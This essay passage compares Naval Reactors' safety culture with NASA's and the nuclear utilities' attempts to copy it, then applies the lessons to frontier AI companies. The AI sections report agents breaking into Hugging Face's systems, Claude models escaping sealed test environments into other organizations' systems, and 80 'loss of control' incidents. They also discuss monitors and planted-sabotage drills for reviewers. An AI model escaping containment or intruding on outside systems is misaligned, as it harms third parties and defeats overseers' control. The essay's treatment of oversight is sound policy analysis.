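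The program did make reactor cores last longer. The first core on Nautilus lasted about two years, while a modern one can last for the life of a submarine. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) describes how the Navy's "platform strategy" for attack submarines lets designers change parts of a ship without redesigning the rest. So a fast-changing technology may have some parts that can change slowly.

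The premise also doesn't fit the dates, because the technology was not mature when Rickover began. His engineers had to work out the requirements for a ship's reactor as well as meet them, and they soon found that many industrial standards they had relied on were only goals. Yet this was when he started reading every letter before it went out, developed two designs at once and tore out suspect pipe. An organization can ask people how they know something before its technology is established, although detailed procedures and examinations have to wait until then.

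### Racing the Soviet Union

The obvious objection to the monopoly argument is that the program had a Soviet rival. In the late 1940s, Navy reports warned that new Soviet submarines had made most American methods of hunting them obsolete. Rickover also had deadlines. In early 1947 he estimated in a draft memo that a nuclear-powered vessel would take five to eight years, and Nautilus got under way almost exactly eight years later.

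The Navy was in an even greater hurry to put Polaris nuclear missiles to sea after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The first Polaris submarine, George Washington, began its first patrol in November 1960 with an S5W reactor, a type already running in an attack submarine. Duncan's tables show that the S5W eventually went into nearly 100 submarines of seven classes. Reusing an existing reactor design helped the program keep up with an urgent military project.

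A race doesn't automatically prevent careful work. Rickover pushed people hard on schedules but still delayed ships when he doubted the evidence. Speed carried more risk outside the reactor compartment, where the Navy started building several more submarines of Thresher's class before it had tried the first one at sea.

But a military race has different effects from a commercial one. A company that falls behind may lose customers and then have less money to catch up, whereas Naval Reactors gained support when the Soviet navy improved. Mills used the reports on Soviet submarines to win over members of an Atomic Energy Commission committee, and Jackson used the Soviet threat to keep Rickover in his job. The Soviet Union couldn't sell reactors to the US Navy, although it could have defeated the United States in a war, which would have been far more serious than losing market share.

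Naval Reactors was able to work under the time pressure of the Soviet race, but that doesn't show it could have kept its standards if it had lost money to a competitor with each delay.

The Soviet navy had repeated reactor accidents even though its shipyards had one customer and no commercial rivals, which is further evidence that a monopoly is not enough. The US Army also had no competitors when it ran SL-1, the reactor that had a fatal accident in 1961. A secure position lets an organization be skeptical, but its leaders may instead use it to hide mistakes or rush work for political reasons.

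### Can any organization reliably prevent accidents?

This question is part of a broader debate, which began in the 1980s, over whether some organizations have learned to run dangerous technology with very few accidents or whether serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later. Others might study how such organizations work if the first view is right, but if the second is, the Navy's record may owe more to its equipment and luck than to anything others could copy.

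*Culture and High Reliability*, a research guide from the podcast Talking About Organizations, credits Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts with coining the term "high-reliability organization" in 1987. They and their colleagues wanted to explain how such organizations resolve the conflict between central control and local action. A complicated system needs central control because no small group understands all of it, but when one failure can quickly cause another, the people on the spot have to act without waiting for headquarters.

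Some of the best-known work took place on aircraft carriers. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, found that people at even the lowest levels could make important decisions. Much of the carrier research concerned flight decks, which Naval Reactors doesn't run, so it isn't direct evidence about the program. If anything, it counts slightly against the one-man argument, because a carrier replaces its captain and much of its crew every few years and still launches and lands aircraft safely.

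In a 1995 study of nuclear submarines, Paul Bierly and J. C. Spender argued that a strong shared culture, which Rickover had done much to create, supported the Navy's formal rules. Crews had learned the same ways of thinking, so headquarters could trust them to make decisions far from shore. On this account, Rickover mattered enormously as the founder of a culture that selection and training could pass on.

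This is a plausible explanation of how submarines work, but it is weaker as proof that culture prevented accidents, because it starts from a successful organization and looks for the cause of its success. A crew with an equally strong culture and a badly designed reactor might still have had an accident.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the opposite view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought accidents were inevitable in systems with two features. In an "interactively complex" system, small failures can combine in ways nobody expected and operators can't immediately understand. In a "tightly coupled" system, each failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. People on the spot need to use their judgment when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted any organization could fully provide both. He considered nuclear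 power stations a clear example.

Rickover's engineers partly addressed this by making their plants simpler and by using large margins and self-stabilizing reactors to give crews time to react. In Perrow's terms, they reduced both complexity and coupling. This would explain Naval Reactors' good record without disproving his theory. It would also mean that anyone who copied the culture but kept a less forgiving technology should expect more accidents.

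Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the evidence to favor the optimists, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war, but he found a long series of near misses. Safety measures themselves caused some of them. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near Thule in Greenland so that its crew could check whether the early-warning radar there was intact. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an enemy attack.

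Sagan also doubted that such organizations learn properly from their mistakes. People conceal errors to avoid blame, and strong discipline and loyalty can make outsiders' criticism easier to dismiss. Naval Reactors has had both problems to some extent. Technicians on the Hampton hid skipped tests, instructors at Charleston protected one another for years, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from judging the program's technical decisions.

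Sagan's objection seems more damaging to Naval Reactors than Perrow's. Perrow's theory allows for a long run without accidents in a simple enough system, so the Navy's record doesn't contradict it. Sagan's evidence shows that a clean record can hide near misses, and the program hasn't published enough to rule this out. But neither showed that careful organizations have as many accidents as careless ones. An organization that can't eliminate its risk may still have good reason to copy methods that reduce it.

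### Which practices depended on what

The two arguments don't apply equally to everything Naval Reactors does. Naming an engineer for each component takes little effort, and a manager with ordinary authority can do it in an organization with many competitors. But delaying a ship for months requires a leader who can resist his superiors and an organization that can survive the delay.

Some practices depend on the leader in a less obvious way. Anyone can ask 40 people to write regular letters, but the letters are useless if the person at the top doesn't read them or punishes bad news. Written dissent leaves a record even when the leader ignores it, so it depends less on him.

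In the table, dependence on the leader means needing someone with unusual authority or persistence. Dependence on the monopoly means needing a single powerful buyer, secure funding or freedom from commercial rivals. Dependence on mature technology means needing to know in advance what normal operation looks like and where danger begins. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has tested the effect of removing these conditions one at a time.

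| Practice | Leader | Monopoly | Mature technology | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named engineer for each matter | Low | Low | Low | Needs only clear assignments and people who stay long enough to answer for them |
| Written concurrence and dissent | Medium | Low | Medium | Somebody must settle disputes fairly, and reviewers need solid knowledge |
| Regular letters to the director | High | Low | Low | The director must read them and welcome bad news |
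| Fault reports and critiques | Medium | Low | Low | People must believe that honesty is safe |
| Resident field offices | Medium | Medium | Low | A supplier with other customers might refuse them |
| Fixed-fee contracts | Low | High | Low | The buyer must be willing to pay for overruns |
| Review by a second laboratory | Low | High | Low | Somebody must pay for two sets of experts |
| Director chooses the officers | High | Low | Low | The result depends on one person's judgment |
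| Careers lasting decades | Low | High | High | Jobs must be secure and old knowledge must stay useful |
| Repeated examinations | Low | Low | High | Examiners must know what the right answers are |
| Stopping an operation when conditions differ | Medium | Low | Medium | The procedure must describe what to expect |
| Delaying a ship | High | High | Low | Delay is costly and superiors will object |
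| Developing two designs and dropping one | High | High | Low | Half the work may be wasted |
| Large design margins | Medium | High | High | The buyer must accept the cost, and designers must know where damage begins |

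## Attempts to copy the model at NASA and in civilian nuclear power

NASA and the American nuclear utilities have both tried to copy practices from Naval Reactors, so there is some evidence on which ones work elsewhere. The evidence is imperfect because both did most of their copying after an accident, when they also got new equipment and closer attention from Congress. Either of those changes could have made them safer, and an organization that has just had its worst accident will probably do better over the next few years anyway.

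### The Columbia board's comparison

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, and hot air entered through the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing that might have revealed the damage. Managers refused, but the engineers still had to show that the shuttle was in danger. They estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting.

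The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. The board compared the shuttle program with Naval Reactors, with SUBSAFE, and with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. These were its main contrasts with Naval Reactors:

| | Naval Reactors | Shuttle program |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | Managers must look for objections when nobody raises any | Dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through the hierarchy |
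| Technical decisions | Formal letters that other engineers had reviewed | Often presentation slides |
| Past accidents | Regular training, including the Challenger seminar | A voluntary database that engineers used only occasionally |
| Worst cases | Analysis of harm to the plant, people and the environment | Too little preparation |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the Navy rarely waived SUBSAFE requirements, while the shuttle program routinely waived its own. NASA had a list of 4,222 component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 percent. Some of the waivers were unavoidable because parts such as the wings can't have backups. NASA had less excuse for leaving more than a third of the waivers unreviewed for ten years.

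The comparison has some weaknesses. The board chose organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so its comparison can't show whether less successful ones had the same habits. It reported that 2.9 percent of the launches the Aerospace Corporation checked had failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches, but it didn't allow for differences between the rockets. Naval Reactors also had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience, whereas all the shuttles together had spent about three years in orbit.

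A bigger problem is that the board's description doesn't quite fit Naval Reactors. The board said that both Navy programs kept technical authority and its funding separate from program management. That is true of SUBSAFE, and it is true of Naval Reactors in the sense that a submarine project manager can't waive a reactor requirement. But inside Naval Reactors, the director controls both the technical requirements and the budget.

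The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. For instance, it would have decided how seriously to take the foam that hit a booster rocket in October 2002. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board wanted NASA to learn from Naval Reactors, but Naval Reactors had no such authority.

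NASA had received similar advice after the Challenger accident in 1986, when a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office within weeks but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff still depended on funding from the programs they were checking. Congress's auditors criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place when Columbia was lost.

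### NASA's technical authority

NASA's first attempt to copy the model was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it announced in July 2003, before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had finished its report. The center has a small permanent staff and can call on experts from across the agency to do independent tests and analyses. For example, if engineers doubted that a wing panel could withstand a foam strike, the center could fire foam at one, as the board did after the accident. The center resembles the second laboratory at Naval Reactors, but it only gives advice.

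At a September 2003 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that NASA was promoting safety changes that didn't seem to address the problems the board had found. He probably meant the new center. At a later hearing described by SpaceRef, Gehman, the board's chairman, predicted that cost and schedule pressure would return within 12 to 18 months. He wanted a process that would expose problems by then without relying on senior managers to step in.

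A NASA team that studied what the board's findings meant for the whole agency accepted that NASA's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. NASA then made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his power to individual experts called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for a technical field across the agency. A program needed the warrant holder's approval for any exception to a requirement. Headquarters funded the warrant holders, and they could not report to a program manager.

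Like a cognizant engineer, a warrant holder was a named individual who answered for technical decisions. But a cognizant engineer works in the section that looks after the equipment, while the warrant holders formed a separate network and relied on "trusted agents" around the agency for information.

On the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, the fuel tank shed another large piece of foam. The foam missed the shuttle, but it came from a part of the tank that NASA had considered changing and had left alone. NASA then grounded the fleet for another year. The warrant system was too new to be judged fairly on this flight, but its extra approvals hadn't prevented a misjudgment that most of the experts shared.

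After that flight, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, and the chief engineer moved technical authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments at NASA's centers and to a chief engineer for each project. Each project's chief engineer answered to the center's director instead of the program manager. Before a launch, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for a safe flight. The program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety organization would check that it had done so.

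NASA has only partly carried out the board's main recommendation, which was for a single body with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* claims that the agency's arrangement carries out the recommendation, but it lists separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. NASA (2013) describes technical authorities who approve waivers and whose funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee. But a center director has some reason to care about cost and schedule, because the center needs programs to give its engineers work.

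The revision brought NASA closer to Naval Reactors in one way, by again making the engineers who understood the equipment responsible for its requirements. The board had admired this feature of the Navy program, although its own recommendation implied a more separate body.

### An objection in 2006

The new arrangement faced a serious test within months. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the next shuttle because more foam might come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would increase schedule pressure later. The two men recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station. The shuttle flew safely in July.

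The flight's success doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But in 2006 the objections reached the head of the agency in writing before the launch, whereas in 2003 the engineers' doubts hadn't reached the managers making the decision. As with written dissent at Naval Reactors, one person heard the arguments and took responsibility for the decision. The objectors still couldn't stop the launch, though a stronger version of the board's authority might have let them.

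NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing another. It had lost two in the first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(111/113)<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.68

NASA would therefore have had about a two-in-three chance of the same result even if nothing had improved. It had also changed the fuel tank, begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and prepared to rescue a stranded crew. The later flights provide almost no evidence about whether technical authority made the shuttle safer.

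The evidence that the reform lasted is better. In February 2017, a team began reviewing whether the agency was still meeting the board's intent (NASA, 2018). A later decision memo (NASA, 2018) records that the Mission Support Council ordered no change to the structure or the independent funding. This was NASA's opinion of its own arrangements, and it doesn't show how often technical authorities had refused a waiver. But NASA kept the independent funding for more than a decade, whereas the post-Challenger office never had any. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* still describes technical authority as part of the agency's "system of checks and balances".

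### Rickover after Three Mile Island

Civilian nuclear power adopted the Navy's technology long before it adopted the Navy's organization. The Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters, notes that by the mid-1950s the Navy's main reactor contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, were starting full-scale commercial plants with utilities. The civilian industry also employed veterans of the nuclear Navy, including all the men in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began in March 1979.

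Eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover told a House subcommittee that he wouldn't judge it (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979). He said that he didn't yet have all the facts, that naval and commercial plants were too different, and that the dispute over who should pay might go to court.

Rickover explained some of the differences between naval and civilian reactors. A naval reactor has to withstand much greater shocks than the earthquakes that civilian designers plan for, and it has to change power much faster than a civilian one. When a power station stops, other stations on the grid can supply its customers, but a ship has nothing to replace its reactor. Rickover said that these demands had led him to build large margins into almost every part of the plant. He also resisted pressure to reduce them. He calculated that removing 100 tons of shielding from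 a typical submarine would make it only 2 percent lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

Rickover warned the subcommittee against looking for a "gimmick". An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for one procedure for identifying faulty equipment. The admiral got it, but it didn't solve his problem. Rickover thought that the parts of his program depended on each other, and that nobody could discard the ones they disliked or found too hard.

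If Rickover's program was strictly indivisible, as he claimed, a partial copy should fail. But he had a reason to say so, since many people wanted to take parts of it from him. He also conceded in the same testimony that his methods might not be the only way. For example, he insisted on training beginners on real reactors because mistakes on a simulator have no consequences, but utilities could hardly let trainees practice emergencies on a reactor supplying a city. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pushed utilities toward simulators that closely matched their own control rooms.

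According to Atomic Insights, when a senator asked Rickover in his final testimony whether civilian reactors could operate safely, he answered "Absolutely, sir."

### A warning that nobody passed on

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the accident had a close precedent. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time.

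An engineer at the manufacturer realized that the same mistake could uncover the core of a reactor running at higher power, and urged his company to send operators clearer instructions. The company still hadn't sent them when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island more than a year later.

At Naval Reactors, headquarters would have been responsible for both plants' procedures and could have changed them. The civilian industry had dozens of utilities, several manufacturers and a regulator that concentrated on equipment, but none of them was responsible for making sure that lessons from one plant reached another. Kemeny's commission wanted the industry to set standards for good management and have independent reviewers check whether they were met. The utilities had already begun planning an organization to do this.

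### How INPO works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, opened in Atlanta in December 1979. The utilities paid for it, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of Nautilus. Zack Pate, a former submarine officer who had worked for Rickover, ran it from 1984 to 1998. Many of the staff also came from the nuclear Navy.

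INPO's plant evaluations resemble the Navy's examinations of ships. Roughly every two years, a team of perhaps 20 people, some from other utilities, spends about two weeks at a plant watching people work, reading records, and interviewing staff. A visiting engineer may notice that the plant's mechanics skip a step, and may also bring a better method back to their own plant.

INPO also accredits training programs, analyzes faults at individual plants, and warns the others. If a relief valve stuck open at one plant today, INPO could tell every other operator and later check whether they had acted on the warning.

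INPO lacks most of the power Rickover had. It doesn't design reactors or choose the people who run them. It can't order a plant to shut down or fine its owner. Utilities kept their different designs, so their plants couldn't share one set of detailed procedures, as ships of the same class can.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO could influence companies without this power. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, which gave well-run utilities a selfish reason to worry about badly run ones.

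Many utility managers had spent their careers at coal plants, where running equipment until it broke could make sense. Rees described INPO as trying to replace this attitude with one closer to the nuclear Navy's. INPO at first had trouble getting top executives to listen. It then began giving each plant an overall rating, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst, and Pate showed the ratings to the chief executives at a private annual meeting.

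A chief executive who has told his board that his plant is about average may see it listed near the bottom at INPO's meeting, in front of people whose opinion he values and who understand the rating. He may then have to explain what he plans to do. INPO was applying a version of Rickover's rule that one identifiable person must be responsible, in this case someone who could approve the money for repairs.

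Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Since the members pay for one another's accidents, the insurer has good reason to want honest ratings.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the strongest pressure on nuclear companies. It can inspect, fine and close plants, and its staff can read INPO's evaluations. Rees thought INPO depended on such a regulator, because a company that ignored its peers could expect worse treatment from the government.

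INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential so that workers will speak freely to its teams. A public-interest group sued for reports held by the Commission, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Commission could withhold them. Confidentiality helps INPO learn about faults, but people living near a plant can't find out that other utilities consider it badly run, and outsiders have the same difficulty with Naval Reactors.

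### What happened to the plants

Civilian plants improved greatly after 1980. These approximate averages for American reactors come from INPO's counts of shutdowns, the Energy Information Administration's figures on output and the Commission's dose reports:

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor in a year of operation | 7 | Under 2 | Under 1 |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 66% | 88% |
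| Workers' total radiation dose per reactor (rem) | 790 | 330 | 120 |

The fall in automatic shutdowns is the most impressive change in INPO's first decade. Each shutdown strains equipment and tests the crew, so fewer is generally better. But a utility can also reduce the number by making its protection circuits less sensitive, which might be sensible or dangerous.

The output figures are less convincing because many reactors were shut down for long periods in 1980 for modifications that regulators required after Three Mile Island. Output had been about 64 percent of the maximum in 1978, before the accident, and was barely higher in 1990. Most of the later improvement came after INPO had been operating for ten years.

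INPO wasn't the only possible cause. The Commission imposed many new requirements, operators gained experience, and utilities closed some poorly performing plants in the 1990s. Companies also wanted their expensive reactors to produce more electricity. Because every utility joined INPO, there are no similar American plants outside it to use as a comparison.

Even so, INPO probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. It spread lessons that the industry had failed to share, and the improvement was broad, as one would expect from an organization that put pressure on the worst plants. Two cases show more clearly how its methods worked and where they failed.

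### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The Commission had learned that control room staff, including supervisors, had been sleeping on duty for months.

INPO had been warning the company for years about its management of the plant. The ratings and private meetings had embarrassed the company's executives but hadn't fixed the problem, and INPO had no further step of its own that could force the executives to fix it.

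After the shutdown, the company proposed a recovery plan that dealt mostly with the plant. INPO blamed corporate management, and Pate said so in a scathing letter to the company in January 1988 that rejected the plan as inadequate. The letter also reached the Commission. In the following weeks, the president resigned and the chairman retired early. The Commission later fined the company $1.25 million and fined some of the operators individually. The reactors restarted in 1989 under new management.

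INPO understood the company better than the Commission did, and its judgment helped remove the people responsible. But its pressure worked only after the Commission had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen. Naval Reactors could have acted much sooner against a crew that slept on watch, because its director doesn't need to persuade the ship's owner.

The case supports Rees's view that INPO and the regulator depended on each other. Without the Commission, the executives might have gone on ignoring INPO, and the Commission alone might have settled for better discipline in the control room and left the same people in charge of the company.

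### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, was also the site of INPO's most embarrassing failure. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor vessel's steel lid found a hole in it the size of a pineapple. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the high-pressure water.

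The lining hadn't broken, and the plant had emergency cooling systems in case it did. But the corrosion had been growing for years, and there had been signs of it. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and workers hadn't cleaned all of it off. Rust had clogged air filters so quickly that staff had to replace them every day or two. People at the plant got used to the deposits and the clogged filters, much as NASA had got used to foam.

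INPO's evaluators visited the plant while the hole was growing and didn't recognize the danger, although the industry had known for years that boric acid could corrode steel. In late 2001 the regulator's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection, but the Commission let the plant run until February. Its inspector general later found that the Commission had made this decision largely to spare the company money.

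INPO knew about the problem at Peach Bottom but couldn't force a solution. At Davis-Besse it didn't know, so more power wouldn't have helped. The plant had been running well, and a low number of unplanned shutdowns could have made it look healthier than it was. An evaluator visiting for two weeks sees a rusty filter, but someone permanently on site can see that workers have changed it 50 times. Naval Reactors has field offices for this reason, although Charleston showed that they can miss things too. The Commission also had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, so having people on site wasn't enough. Someone also had to ask where the rust came from.

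In November 2002, INPO sent its members an analysis of the failure. Two years later, it published principles for safety culture that included a questioning attitude. This was a reasonable response, but asking plants to value doubt is easier than checking whether an engineer has followed up on a particular doubt.

### What moved and what did not

Rickover was too pessimistic about copying parts of his program. NASA gave the people who approve waivers separate funding, and the utilities set up regular outside examinations, without adopting the rest of the Navy's system. Both practices lasted for many years after their founders left. They also gave people with doubts a way to reach a NASA administrator or a chief executive.

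Neither NASA nor the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave one long-serving expert control over design, training and operation. NASA's administrator changes when the president does, and no utility would have let INPO's president choose its managers. The Navy's safety margins were also hard to copy. NASA couldn't rebuild the shuttle so that a damaged wing would fail slowly, and utilities already owned their plants. If reviewers in such an organization miss a problem, its hardware may tolerate the error less well than a naval reactor would.

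The Navy's example alone was also not enough to spread these practices. NASA had begun studying the Navy's submarine programs before the Columbia accident, but it created an independent technical authority only afterward. It took the accident at Three Mile Island to bring the utilities together in INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make the worst performers listen to it.

INPO is the more useful precedent for companies, and for proposals to create an INPO for AI, because its members were mostly private businesses. But they rarely competed for customers. In the 1980s most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they could share maintenance practices without losing sales, and state regulators generally let them recover their costs.

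That changed somewhat from the late 1990s, when many states opened electricity generation to competition and some utilities sold their reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with others and found no evidence that safety had declined. Some measures may have improved. INPO's methods could therefore survive at least some commercial pressure.

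Nuclear plant owners all sold the same product, electricity, and made it with similar old reactors. An owner that closed a plant for six months to replace a corroded reactor lid lost a lot of money, but competitors could not use that time to invent a better product and permanently take its customers.

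## Which practices an AI company could adopt by itself

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete much harder than the utilities that founded INPO. But several Naval Reactors practices require neither a regulator nor an agreement between competitors, so a company could start on them next month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have already adopted parts of some of these practices.

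OpenAI and Anthropic both have recent failures to learn from. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's Claude models also escaped test environments that should have been sealed off and got into other organizations' systems.

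### The claim on paper

A reviewer needs a definite claim to review, such as the claim in the valve example that the valve closes within 10 seconds. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases first. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

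In September 2026, OpenAI published a post about safety cases for training its models. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company said in November that its new outside assessments complement these safety cases. Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose.

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to release the model. Using one counts as technical skepticism only when other competent people try to find fault with it.

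### A name for each claim

As of 2025, committees did much of the safety review at the largest companies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of published policies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind had councils that approved its response when a model reached a warning level. Anthropic's policy that year also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for carrying out the whole policy. He was one identifiable person, but his job was closer to that of the director of Naval Reactors than to that of a cognizant engineer. If the software that monitors a model missed an attack, it could still be unclear who had vouched for it.

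A company could assign each claim in its safety case to one named engineer. That engineer would have to know the evidence for the claim, keep looking for problems after the release, and explain any failure.

Naval Reactors relies on long careers because a reactor part such as a seal may last ten years. An AI company may replace a model after a year or two, so an engineer could stay responsible for a claim about a model throughout its life without spending decades in the job. It is harder to give her time to follow the old model when the company wants her to work on the next one.

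### Written concurrence and dissent

Anthropic sends different parts of its risk report to different outside specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data.

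METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This written dissent is useful because METR accepted the conclusion while disputing a step in the reasoning.

METR did not publish its review until 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed, whereas Naval Reactors collects objections before it issues a decision.

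A company could get earlier objections from its own staff. It would need a rule that no release goes ahead until the listed specialists have either signed off or explained in writing why they won't, and a chief executive who reads the objections. It could also publish how many dissents reached the chief executive each year and how often the dissenter won, which would give outsiders more information than Bowman's assurances did.

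Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can bypass the company's executives and take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get an uncensored copy of the lab's findings. An engineer at Naval Reactors who loses an argument with the director has no such route, so OpenAI's rule is better on this point. OpenAI could offer the same route to its own engineers.

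### A second team

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's 2025 pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR reviewed the same report, using internal documents, written answers from the company and interviews with key employees. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's released models. This was the closest the AI industry had come to having one laboratory check another's work, as Bettis does for Knolls in the Naval Reactors program.

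The main drawback is that the company needs a second set of experts, who could otherwise be building the next model. How they are paid also matters. The naval laboratories earn fixed fees, while employees of AI companies often own shares that may gain value from a successful release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. An internal team could hardly meet that standard, but the company could at least avoid tying the team's bonuses to release dates.

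Hiring an outside firm doesn't automatically solve this. One of OpenAI's new assessors, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may find faults that nobody else can, but someone more independent would still need to judge whether OpenAI had dealt with them.

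### Examined competence

AI companies test their models constantly, but there is little sign that they examine the staff who judge the results. OpenAI (2026) lists the subjects of its Frontier Governance Framework, which include risk assessment, security, incident response and advice from outside experts, but not staff competence. AI companies hire through difficult technical interviews, yet a brilliant researcher may still be bad at noticing that a model has cheated on a test.

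A company could examine its reviewers by planting faults, so that it knows the right answers in advance. Engineers could train a model to sabotage some of its tasks, mix the records of those tasks with ordinary ones, and see which sabotaged tasks a reviewer catches. This exam would be more like a casualty drill than a written test, and sharing answer keys, as sailors have done, would help less if the faults changed every time.

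A short exam wouldn't prove much. A reviewer who normally misses 26 percent of faults would still have a 5 percent chance of finding all ten in a set of ten:

(1 − 0.26)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05

The examiners would therefore need dozens of planted faults to tell a good reviewer from an excellent one.

Companies should also examine the AI systems that do part of the reviewing. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key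 details.

If the first and second teams use the same model to read their records, they may miss the same things. OpenAI has begun testing this part of its system by having METR stress-test its monitors, the tools it uses to look for misbehavior by its models. It has provisionally agreed to a second round.

### Reporting faults

AI companies have disclosed several serious incidents, but outsiders know little about the small ones. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

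A count of 80 is hard to interpret because the models may misbehave often, or the staff may be good at recording minor events. The thousands of reports from the Navy's land-based reactors were reassuring only because government auditors could read a sample.

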